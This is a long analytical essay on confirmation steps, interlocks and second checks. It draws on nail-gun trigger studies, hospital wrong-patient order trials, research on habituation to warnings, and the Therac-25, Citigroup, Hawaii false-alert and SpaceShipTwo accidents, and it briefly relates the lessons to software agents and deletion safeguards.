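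The concern has a physical basis, because the user of a sequential gun must keep pushing the nose down while the finger moves. Lowe, Albers and Hudock measured effort as the force on the hand multiplied by the time it lasted. With a typical amount of time spent just holding the gun, contact trip required 30% less total effort per nail on flat work and 38% less on upright work. They tested only one carpenter, partly because experiments with contact-trip guns are dangerous, and that carpenter had little practice with the guns used. At the speed and force they expected of a practised user, the advantage fell to 3% and 15%, because most of the effort goes into supporting the gun.

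*Finger Tendon Travel Associated with Sequential Trigger Nail Gun Use* (Lowe, Albers and colleagues, 2012) measured how far the finger tendons slide with each trigger pull. For six volunteers, the total came to less than 60 meters over a heavy day of about 1,700 nails. Researchers studying keyboard work had proposed 55 meters a day as a low-risk limit and 145 as a high-risk one. One contractor's estimate of 3,500 nails a day would roughly double the distance but keep it under the higher limit. Nobody has validated either limit for triggers, and the measurement doesn't include the force on the tendons.

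In the surveys from 2010–2013, three users of each trigger reported a strain injury from the past year, or 0.09 per 10,000 hours for contact trip and 0.08 for sequential. The intervals, 0.02–0.26 and 0.02–0.23, are too wide to show that the rates are equal. In 2005–2007 the rates were 0.41 for contact trip and 0.11 for sequential, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

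Even at the upper end of its interval, the sequential trigger's strain injury rate is 0.23 per 10,000 hours, about a third of the 0.7 acute injuries that the trigger appears to prevent over the same number of hours. The comparison covers only strain that apprentices noticed within a year, so it doesn't show what decades of trigger pulls might do.

### What the surveys cannot show

Nobody assigned the triggers at random. Contractors usually buy the guns, and apprentices often move between employers, which is one reason the researchers considered a randomized trial impractical. A contractor who insists on sequential triggers may also run a safer site in other ways, which would exaggerate the triggers' benefit. But some contractors used sequential guns for framing and contact trip for sheathing. Over 70% of the injuries in the 1999–2002 interviews came from framing tasks such as joining studs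 and trusses, or from nailing at an angle, so this division of work would make sequential triggers look worse than they are. The adjustment for training and time in the union corrects for neither bias.

The apprentices also estimated their own hours, and the estimates look high. The 743 in the trigger comparison reported an average of about 925 hours with a nail gun, while all 1,413 apprentices who built houses averaged 937 hours of house-building work of any kind. Unless the smaller group worked far more than the rest, many of them probably counted time when they weren't holding the gun. If they overestimated equally for both triggers, the true injury rates are higher than the table shows, but the ratio is unaffected. Some may also have named the wrong trigger. CPWR warns that the two look exactly alike and that some guns can switch between them. Random mix-ups would usually pull the ratio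 towards 1.

All the apprentices belonged to one union in one region, where the researchers, the union and builders had been working on nail-gun safety for years, so injury rates elsewhere may be quite different. The direction of the effect should hold more widely, because recoil works the same way on a non-union site. The exact ratio is less certain, but the surveys, the case reviews and the mechanics of the trigger all support a real reduction in injuries.

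### What carries over to software

The nail-gun evidence shows that requiring steps in a fixed order can prevent a substantial share of accidents without anyone having to pay attention. The adjusted ratio implies about 41% fewer injuries per hour with sequential guns, but many injuries remain. In the comparison, 32 apprentices still hurt themselves with sequential guns.

The 41% figure is not evidence about AI agents, because most of the injuries that the trigger prevents come from unintended discharges. Some software errors are similar. A program might send a payment twice because the reply to the first request never arrived, much as recoil fires a second nail, and requiring a fresh authorization for each payment would stop it. But an agent that deletes the wrong database usually intended to delete that database and was wrong to. If the system requires a preview before each deletion, the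 agent can comply by requesting the preview and then the deletion, and still delete the wrong database.

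## Experiments on repeated warnings, re-entry and double checks

A nail gun's sequential trigger protects even a distracted carpenter, but a confirmation helps only if the person answering it notices something wrong. Hospitals have measured how often people do. Doctors and nurses order drugs and tests on a computer while looking after several patients, and they sometimes work in the wrong patient's record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because they had accidentally opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

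### A click compared with re-entry

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of two kinds of confirmation in a large hospital system. One group of clinicians saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and clicked once to confirm them. Another group had to re-enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the screen would open. A control group had no extra step. The trial ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions.

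Counting wrong-patient orders is difficult because staff seldom report them. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page on the team's research, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. The team instead searched computer records for a pattern it called "retract-and-reorder", counting every order that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and places for a different patient within the next 10. If a doctor orders a blood thinner for Ms. Jones, cancels it three minutes later and then orders it for Ms. Johnson, the doctor probably meant the first order for Ms. Johnson.

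To check the measure, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and found that 170 of 223 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. In the 2009 records of four hospitals, the method indicated 5,246 wrong-patient orders, which Columbia University converts to a rate of 58 per 100,000.

In the trial, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.84, 95% interval 0.72 to 0.98). Re-entry reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.50 to 0.71), although Columbia's page gives 41%. The click's interval nearly reaches 1, so its benefit could be very small. Re-entry clearly did better, with odds about 29% lower than the click's (0.60 ÷ 0.84 = 0.71).

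These figures may understate the effect, because about a quarter of the events counted are not wrong-patient orders, and checking the patient's identity would not prevent those. If their number was the same in all three groups, the click prevented about 21% of wrong-patient orders and re-entry prevented just over half.

A more serious weakness is that the measure counts only errors that clinicians themselves caught within minutes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, acknowledge this but argue that near misses have the same causes as errors that harm patients and are up to 100 times as common. Shared causes are plausible when a clinician picks the wrong record, but a clinician who has just typed a patient's initials might feel sure of the patient and be less likely to look again. Cancellations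 would then fall more than wrong orders, and the trial could not detect this.

The interviews also help explain why a confirming click does so little to prevent wrong-patient orders. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions explained 80.6% of these orders. Only 10.6% came from clicking the name next to the right one in a list, the slip that designers had assumed caused most of them. A doctor writing orders for Ms. Johnson might open Ms. Jones's record to answer a nurse's question, then go back to thinking about Ms. Johnson with the wrong record still open. The doctor now mistakenly believes that Ms. Johnson's record is open, much as Norman was mistaken about his screen when he closed the wrong window. A box asking for confirmation doesn't correct that belief, because the doctor expects to be asked and clicks to confirm.

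A doctor can't complete re-entry by reflex. If the wrong record is open and the doctor types Ms. Johnson's initials and age from memory, they won't match the record and the order screen will stay shut. Re-entry works less well if the doctor copies the details from the screen, because they will match the wrong patient. The doctor then has to catch the error by noticing the name while copying it.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar gate at a hospital in the Bronx. Clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. They could retry once in case they had mistyped, but a second wrong entry blocked them from continuing. Wrong-patient events fell by 35%, from 6.1 a week to 4. The before-and-after comparison covered only eight weeks and had no control group, so the drop from about 49 events to 32 could be partly chance. Staff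 said the prompt made them notice the wrong patient before they had typed anything, so some of the benefit may come from the interruption itself.

During testing, the Bronx team also found and fixed two faults in the gate. Some orders went through without the prompt appearing, and clinicians who had misidentified a patient could not place orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session, or 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well. In Adelman's trial, it added 6.6 seconds.

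### A forced pause

A simpler way to slow people down is to stop them from closing the prompt immediately. In *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (2015), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues studied a dialog that clinicians could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds. According to *The Hospitalist*, the dialog showed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number, and the five New York emergency departments using it handled 250,000 visits a year.

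Wrong-patient orders initially fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change. The study was observational, because every clinician in these departments got the dialog. The initial reduction held up when the researchers compared the trend with that for inpatients, so a general improvement in the hospitals is unlikely to explain it. It is harder to rule out that changes in staff and procedures affected the two-year figure.

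Clinicians looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds each time, or about 2.1 minutes per shift, which implies about 30 dialogs per shift. Because wrong-patient orders are rare, preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physician time, or roughly 1,300 dialogs. Clinicians would have noticed and corrected these errors anyway. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach a patient, and the pause reduces both by the same proportion, preventing one error from reaching a patient would take about 150 hours.

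*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* notes, in discussing Green's results, that clinicians backed out of about one session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. That is about six abandoned sessions for each event prevented. Presumably the clinicians would have spotted most of these errors before placing an order even without the dialog, but some may have been errors that nobody would have caught, which the measure does not count.

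One experiment suggests that a pause longer than 2.5 seconds is not better. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people online to review games, one of them on a website that the researchers secretly ran. That site showed what looked like a system dialog. It asked some people for permission to store a website cookie, which is harmless, and others for access to every file on the computer.

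With an ordinary dialog, 51% approved the dangerous request and 57% the harmless one. A moving highlight followed by a five-second wait reduced these to 27% and 36%, and a ten-second wait to 19% and 24%. The longer wait made people less likely to approve either request but did not help them tell the two apart. Each delay group had fewer than 40 people, so the percentages are rough. For email, *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, describes an experiment in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could click a link. They fell for fewer fraudulent messages, but the wait slowed their handling of all the others.

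### How attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something as it repeats. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. In another fMRI study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a steeper decline for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They conclude that habituation does not come from laziness or carelessness, which many contractors blamed for nail-gun injuries.

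A single scanner session cannot show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day they saw 40 different warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time. The average number of points where their eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to make up for the decline.

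The scanner study measured attention, not what people chose to do, and nobody normally sees 160 warnings a day. In the same paper, Vance and colleagues report a three-week experiment in which 102 students downloaded and reviewed apps on their own phones each weekday. Before each download, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They saw fewer than five lists a day on average. About a third of the apps requested something alarming, such as permission to delete photos or charge purchases to a credit card. The researchers had told the students to reject these apps, tested them on the rule, and warned them that they could lose course credit if they broke it too often.

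At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%. They knew the rule and had a reason to follow it, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the decline. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejecting a risky app roughly doubled, which suggests that fewer prompts, further apart, would hold attention better.

#### Warnings that change their appearance

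Vance and colleagues gave the other students a polymorphic warning, which changed its look each time and had 16 variants, half of them animated. These students' rate fell from 87% to 76%, so the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. In *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), Anderson, Vance and colleagues had already tested such warnings on 25 people in a scanner and on 80 others whose mouse movements they recorded, and attention faded more slowly in those tests too.

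Changing the appearance delays habituation but does not stop it. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. At that rate, students with changing warnings would also have fallen to 55% after about six weeks. This estimate extends the trend beyond the data, but *SoK* also predicts that such warnings will eventually lose their effect. The results also exclude students who dropped out in the first week, who may have been the least willing to put up with the warnings.

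#### Dialogs that make people handle the text

Another approach is to make people interact with the important text before they can continue. In another of their experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. At first "yes" was the only answer available, and one line of text counted the dialogs so far. Then that line changed to an instruction to press "no". With an ordinary dialog, only 14% of people did so the first time. High-contrast colors made almost no difference, at 15%. A highlight followed by a delay raised the share to 59%, and having to retype the line before pressing "yes" raised it to 73%. The other 27% of the retyping group missed the instruction the first time, although they had to type it out before they could press "yes".

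The experiment tested every design after heavy repetition, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced attention to each one. A year later, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in *Harder to Ignore?* and included people who had seen the dialog only once or three times before the line changed. With an ordinary dialog, repetition reduced the share of people who responded to the change by a factor of three. There was no such decline with the two designs that made people retype the text or sweep the mouse across it.

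Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran the test with the ordinary dialog and the mouse sweep, then added a version in which people earned a small bonus for each correct click and lost the whole amount if they clicked through a genuine warning. In an online study of 1,236 people, repetition again led people to miss the instruction, and the prospect of losing money reduced their errors. Larger bonuses had more effect than small ones, and people who had just lost their bonus were slightly more careful for a while. A drawback of the retyping design is that people do not get faster at it with practice, as they do with the mouse sweep.

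In all these tests the dialog was the participants' main task, whereas people at work usually want to finish something else. Busse and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. The hospital trial does not have this problem, and it also found that making people enter information worked better than showing it to them.

#### Habits learned elsewhere

People also bring habits from other software. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced the share who agreed. People were more likely to agree when the dialog resembled a software license agreement, which most of them had presumably accepted many times without reading. The study deliberately varied the wording and buttons, but it inferred the habit from the pattern of answers rather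 than measuring it. If that inference is right, people can accept a new prompt without reading it, even the first time they see it, because it looks familiar.

*I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security notifications, reviews the earlier literature. It reports that most quantitative studies still find that users dismiss these notifications more often than designers would like. One explanation is habituation, and another is that people misunderstand the warning.

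### Reading a warning and going ahead anyway

A person can pay attention to a warning and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the largest experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, the gaming website asked people to install a plug-in. The listed publisher was "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of the letter o, for others. With an ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the plug-in when the publisher was genuine and 61% when it was fake, so the publisher's name had almost no influence on the decision.

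When people had to retype the publisher's name, 60% installed the genuine plug-in and 32% (31 of 96) installed the fake. Unlike the ten-second wait, retyping made people more selective. Of the 31 who installed the fake, 23 could afterwards pick out the misspelled name from a list, compared with 9 of the 53 who installed it with the ordinary dialog. Retyping almost eliminated inattention, and most of the remaining errors came from people who had seen the name and gone ahead. In pilot tests, such people often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

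The same limit would apply to someone approving a deletion. Typing a database's name can help them notice that it is the wrong database, but only if they know which one is right.

### A second person

A second checker might supply that knowledge, depending on how the two people work together. In an independent check, the second person reaches an answer without knowing the first person's answer. For example, a nurse and a colleague separately work out a child's dose from the prescription and the child's weight, then compare results. In a primed check, the second person knows the first answer. The nurse says "That's 4 milliliters, isn't it?" and the colleague looks at the syringe and agrees.

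Many approval schemes prime the checker by design, because the checker starts from someone else's finished decision. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes a hospital where doctors entered prescriptions on a computer and a nurse verified and countersigned each one, to catch typing errors and drugs picked wrongly from a menu. Because the nurse started from the doctor's order, an unusual entry might stand out, but a plausible wrong dose would be easy to accept.

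Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses. Nurses carried one out for more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 of the checks were independent and 3,296 were primed. Where the rules required a check, doses that got one had 0.89 times the odds of an error compared with those that did not (interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

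Where a double check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times the odds in unchecked doses, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.95. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or those who chose to double-check may have been more careful in general. This observational study can't separate the two explanations. With only 36 cases, it also provides almost no evidence about how well independent checks work.

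A simulated flight experiment gives another reason for caution about double checks. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to flag, and just as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Both crew members relied on the same automated system, so a single error in it could mislead them both, which is a common-cause failure.

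Second checkers face the same distractions as everyone else. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* reports that interrupted nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic failed to detect errors in several critical details when they verified medicines. If interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders, a colleague who is also prone to interruption is a poor safeguard against them.

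### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Type of evidence | Effect found | Time cost | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | Randomized trial (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% lower odds of a wrong-patient event (interval 2–28%) | One click per session | No follow-up after the seven-month trial |
| Re-entry | Randomized trial (Adelman and colleagues) | 40% lower odds (29–50%) | 4 to 7 seconds per session | No follow-up after the trial; retyping resisted repetition in online experiments |
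| Forced delay | Observational, before and after (Green and colleagues) | 30% fewer wrong-patient orders | 4.2 seconds per dialog; 1.5 hours per event prevented | 24.8% fewer after two years |
| Changing appearance | Randomized field experiment (Vance and colleagues) | 76% of risky apps rejected after three weeks, against 55% with a fixed design | Not reported | Declines more slowly, from 87% at the start |
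| Second person, nearly always primed | Observational (Westbrook and colleagues) | No clear reduction where required; 29% lower odds where optional | 6.4 minutes per check | Not measured |

The percentages do not give a reliable ranking. Green's dialog was essentially Adelman's click with a delay added, so its 30%, compared with 16% for the click, suggests that the delay helps. But Green studied only emergency departments, where errors are more common, and did not assign clinicians at random. The figures for apps measure whether students obeyed a rule they had just learned, not whether they noticed that the wrong record was open.

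Re-entry has the strongest evidence of the five, because a large randomized trial tested it on people doing their ordinary jobs. However, at 6.6 seconds per prompt, 30 prompts a shift would take a little over three minutes, and 300 would take more than half an hour.

### Reducing errors without a prompt

Some hospitals instead display the patient's photograph at the top of the electronic record to help clinicians notice when they have the wrong patient. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients and found fewer wrong-patient orders when a photograph was displayed. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds of such errors, the same reduction as for re-entry in Adelman's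 trial. Both studies are observational, and patients who have a photograph on file may differ from those who arrive in an emergency without one. But a photograph doesn't need to be dismissed, and it stays in view while the clinician works.

Names can have a similar effect. Newborn wards often labeled babies "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Johnson" until their parents chose a name. In another before-and-after comparison, Adelman's team switched to labels that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", and near misses in one 50-bed unit fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. The change follows Norman's advice to make the object of an action more prominent.

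US guidance from 2016 recommended that clinicians have only one patient record open at a time, because interruptions can leave them in the wrong record. Spector and colleagues describe a later randomized trial, with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders, in which this limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders compared with allowing up to four open records. Weatherford and colleagues add that clinicians under such limits reported using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally, which created new risks.

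The updated US guidance has dropped the limit. It recommends photographs, scanning a barcode on the patient's wristband at important points in care and, with weaker evidence, checking physical features such as fingerprints or palm veins. Weatherford and colleagues' summary of the recommended practices does not include re-entry, but according to Columbia's page, the guide recommends entering the patient's initials before signing an order.

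Scanning a wristband compares the patient in the bed with the order on the screen, so the check does not depend on the nurse remembering or reading a name. In one analysis that Weatherford and colleagues cite, hospitals with electronic identification labeled less than a third as many blood samples for the wrong patient as hospitals that relied on manual checks. Nurses can still defeat the scanner by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside, much as a press operator ties down a button.

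## Accidents in which the second step failed

The hospital trials counted errors that clinicians caught within minutes, whereas accident investigations start from errors that nobody caught in time. In the four accidents below, the second step failed for different reasons: people overrode a warning out of habit, a single false belief led to both steps, one step physically caused the other, or the designers had left out an interlock. Most involved more than one of these.

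### Therac-25: resuming with one key

The Therac-25 treated cancer with X-rays or an electron beam. Its manufacturer, AECL, relied largely on software for protection that separate circuits and mechanical interlocks had provided in an earlier model, the Therac-20. Six major accidents followed between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from official documents and court testimony.

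The original design required the operator to set up the machine by hand beside the patient, then leave the room and type the same settings at a console. Treatment could start only if the two sets matched. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, reports that operators complained this took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy the settings by pressing the return key. Operators could then pass the check with a quick series of returns instead of typing every value.

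Another gate followed faults that the software classed as minor. The software paused the treatment, and the operator could press P to proceed with the same settings. The machine allowed this five times before it required a full reset. Many error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

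On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and pressed return to accept the other fields. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units requested. Earlier pauses had only been an inconvenience, so she pressed P to proceed, and the same message came back.

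The screen showed the wrong settings and the wrong dose. The operator had corrected the letter so quickly that one part of the program did not register the change. The turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The beam was too intense for the dose sensors, which gave a low reading. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations done after the accident put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed 180.

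The operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms," and she understood this to mean that an overdose was virtually impossible. Her insensitivity resembles the habituation measured in experiments, but attention alone would not have protected the patient, because someone who read the screen carefully would have concluded that he had received too little radiation.

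Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient. This time the intercom worked, and when she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, she ran into the room. He died of the overdose on May 1. A pause that demanded more of the operator might have spared the first patient a second exposure, but it could not have saved the man treated in April, because the machine paused only after the beam had fired.

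The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students were using it. He found that the students were triggering the fault by editing the settings in unusual ways. Each time, independent interlock circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 had no such interlock, and two patients died because of the fault.

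AECL proposed to correct the software, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safety. In February 1987 it told the company to add a hardware interlock that checked the turntable's position before the beam could start. Leveson and Turner also describe a new circuit that, like the interlock, did not depend on an operator interpreting a message. It stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation.

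### Citigroup: soft and hard blocks on one order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, investigated.

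The trader did check the size of the order, in a field that normally displayed the order's value. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), an outside data feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price of each unit. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total value.

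A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list, and showed only that the system could not find the total, because it lacked market data. The same missing feed had disabled both the trader's own check and the most relevant warning, which is a common-cause failure.

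One more confirmation prompt displayed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, or some 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell, and the trader clicked "OK". Habit is a plausible explanation, since traders could easily click through these pop-ups, but the trader had also just seen a reassuring figure in the field meant to reveal such an error.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to each part of the basket.

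| Outcome | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available for sale when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

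An FCA press release (2024) gives the amount that Citigroup's controls blocked as $255 billion, not $248 billion. The larger figure includes the seven orders that the trading system rejected because data were missing or markets were closed for a holiday, so $248 billion is the better measure of how much the hard blocks stopped.

The same person met soft and hard blocks on the same order within minutes. The soft blocks stopped none of it, and the hard blocks stopped 56% by value. The hard blocks missed the rest because they applied to each stock separately and cancelled only orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each. A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London. Railway left a similar gap when it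 applied its delay on deletions to its dashboard but not its API.

An incident at the same firm in May 2018 exposed another weakness of limits on single orders. A client wanted to transfer a large holding from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it into two smaller orders and got one of them into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The exchange's hard block worked as intended, but it capped the size of each order, not the total across several orders.

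In 2022, slow execution limited the damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the rest of the day, which in effect created a delay window. At 09:07 the trader saw an unexpected figure on a separate risk screen. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the algorithm started selling. By then it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

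The people monitoring for such errors did not help. The team on duty, which was covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate the trading system's 284 alerts about large orders. Another team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

Within two weeks, Citigroup reduced its hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and added a $4 billion hard limit for a whole basket. It also tightened a control that suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far. The firm had relaxed that control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

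The new basket limit would stop an order for $444 billion, but it is about 69 times the size of the intended trade. If a trader typed an extra zero and created an order for $580 million, the basket limit would let it through, and the trader would probably face only soft blocks. A hard limit has to allow the largest legitimate trade, so it can stop only mistaken orders larger than that.

### Hawaii: one belief behind both steps

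On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the state's residents of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Wiley (2018) presented the preliminary findings of Federal Communications Commission (FCC) staff later that month in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

A supervisor started an unannounced drill during a shift change by playing a recorded message over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but by mistake it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". One warning officer later wrote that he had heard only that sentence and believed the threat was real. He selected the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The confirmation prompt read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked yes.

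The operator selected the alert and confirmed it in separate actions, but he based both on the belief that a missile was on its way. If that had been true, "yes" would have been the right answer to the confirmation prompt. The prompt gave him no new information that might have changed his mind.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its staff could not at first determine whether he had believed the attack was real or had picked the wrong line in the menu. Wiley pointed out that the officer had accurately remembered the words "This is not a drill". The FCC's final report accepted that he believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by the state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), records colleagues' statements that the officer had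 confused drills with real events at least twice before.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the action, such as sending a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would help an officer who chose the wrong menu item by mistake, but one who believed a missile was coming would still click yes. Oliveira also recommended requiring a supervisor's password, which could help in either case if the supervisor knew that it was a drill.

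McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a US Senate committee, stated that the officer was the only one who thought the event was real. A required sign-off by a second officer would therefore probably have prevented the alert, but this is less certain than the claim that a $4 billion limit stops a $444 billion order. With minutes until a supposed impact, a colleague might defer to an officer who seemed sure, as a nurse might in a primed double check. All the officers on duty had also heard the same recording, so if the supervisor had left out the word "exercise", two of them could have believed the event was real.

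Frequent drills may have contributed too. Oliveira counted 26 earlier run-throughs of the missile checklist. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the agency held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert. The FCC concluded that this frequency, combined with poor safeguards, made a false alert more likely. Tests and live alerts used the same login, menu and confirmation prompt, so every drill also gave staff practice in clicking yes. Other agencies commonly use a separate login or program for live alerts. This helps prevent slips, but an officer who thinks an attack is under way will deliberately open the live system.

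The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced that it had introduced a rule requiring two people to activate and verify both tests and real alerts. It also prepared a message for correcting false alerts, because the harm had lasted much longer than the error. Staff cancelled the alert after about five minutes, but that only stopped the system from sending it again. It did not recall the warnings already on phones or tell anyone that they were false. A false alert is at best a compensable action, and a correction helps less the later it arrives. The official correction took 38 minutes because the agency had no message ready and its staff wrongly believed that they had to consult federal officials before sending one.

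### SpaceShipTwo: a first step that performed the second

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites developed for Virgin Galactic's planned tourist flights. It had a system called the feather, which rotated its twin tail booms upward to slow and steady it on the way back into the atmosphere. Virgin Galactic (2015), in its submission to the accident investigation, says the copilot moved one handle to unlock the feather and later moved a separate handle to extend it. On the test flight of October 31, 2014, the copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound), and the crew was supposed to extend it only after the rocket motor had stopped, near the top of the climb.

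SpaceShipTwo's copilot unlocked the feather at a displayed speed of about Mach 0.82, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015). Virgin Galactic gives Mach 0.92. The cockpit display measured speed relative to the ground and the craft was flying into a headwind, which probably explains the difference.

Close to the speed of sound, the air pushed the tail upward with more force than the feather's actuators could resist, so only the locks were holding the feather down. The feather started to move about a second after the locks opened, and less than two seconds later the craft began to break apart. Neither pilot had touched the second handle. The copilot died, and the pilot was badly injured but survived by parachute.

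The two handles worked as independent steps only at some speeds. Above Mach 1.4, the air pressed the tail down and the actuators could keep the feather closed, so it stayed closed after being unlocked until someone moved the other handle, but at Mach 0.82, unlocking the feather was enough to extend it. A ground test would have missed this problem because, on the ground, extending the feather took both handles.

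The lock handle itself required two movements, first to the right, out of a notch, and then down. Like a nail gun's sequential trigger, the notch could protect against an accidental knock. But the copilot announced "unlocking" as he moved the handle, so he clearly meant to do it. His error was in the timing, which the notch couldn't prevent because it worked the same way at every speed.

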